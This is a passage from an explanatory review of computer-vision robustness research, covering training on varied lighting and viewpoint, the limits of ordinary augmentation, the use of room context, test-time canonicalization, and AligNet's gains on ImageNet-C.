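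Training on varied images nearly solved the problem for lighting, but networks still mislabelled more than a quarter of the images from new viewpoints. Networks trained on variation in one factor and tested on another usually scored at least 10 points lower than networks trained on variation in the tested factor.

Rotating, rescaling or changing the contrast of existing images, as ordinary augmentation does, was a poor substitute for real changes in lighting or material. With equal numbers of original images, networks trained on four sets of real lighting or material changes did better than networks trained on one set with augmentation. This is physically expected, because adjusting a photograph's contrast does not move its shadows.

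The researchers also report that seeing the surrounding room helps. Their ResNet18 figures are hard to interpret because the comparison is supposed to use four training sets, but the scores given for the version without surroundings are the same as those for training on one. In a cleaner test, they blurred the surroundings shown to their own two-part network, which processes the object and the room separately. With heavy blur, accuracy fell from 98% to 94% under new lighting and from 83% to 76% for new viewpoints. A model that ignored the background completely might therefore be less accurate under unfamiliar lighting.

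Trained only on these rendered rooms, the two-part network correctly labelled 69% of objects in photographs of real rooms, compared with 51% for the best method that didn't use human-like training images. The network's design and training objective also differed, so the images may not account for the full 18-point difference.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) adjusts the image instead of the training, converting an unusual image into a more typical version before it reaches the classifier. This raised CLIP's accuracy under contrast changes by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 12 points for the largest changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also make representations more stable under common edits without making them less useful.

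These gains are mostly larger than AligNet's 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, but the tests differ. The comparison also favours the direct remedies, because they were designed for a known change, while AligNet's training did not target lighting or image damage. Training with varied lighting does little for new viewpoints, so human judgements would be more valuable if they also helped with changes that nobody had anticipated. The small and uneven gains on ImageNet-C give little sign of this, but they do not show how aligned models would respond if a lamp or camera moved.
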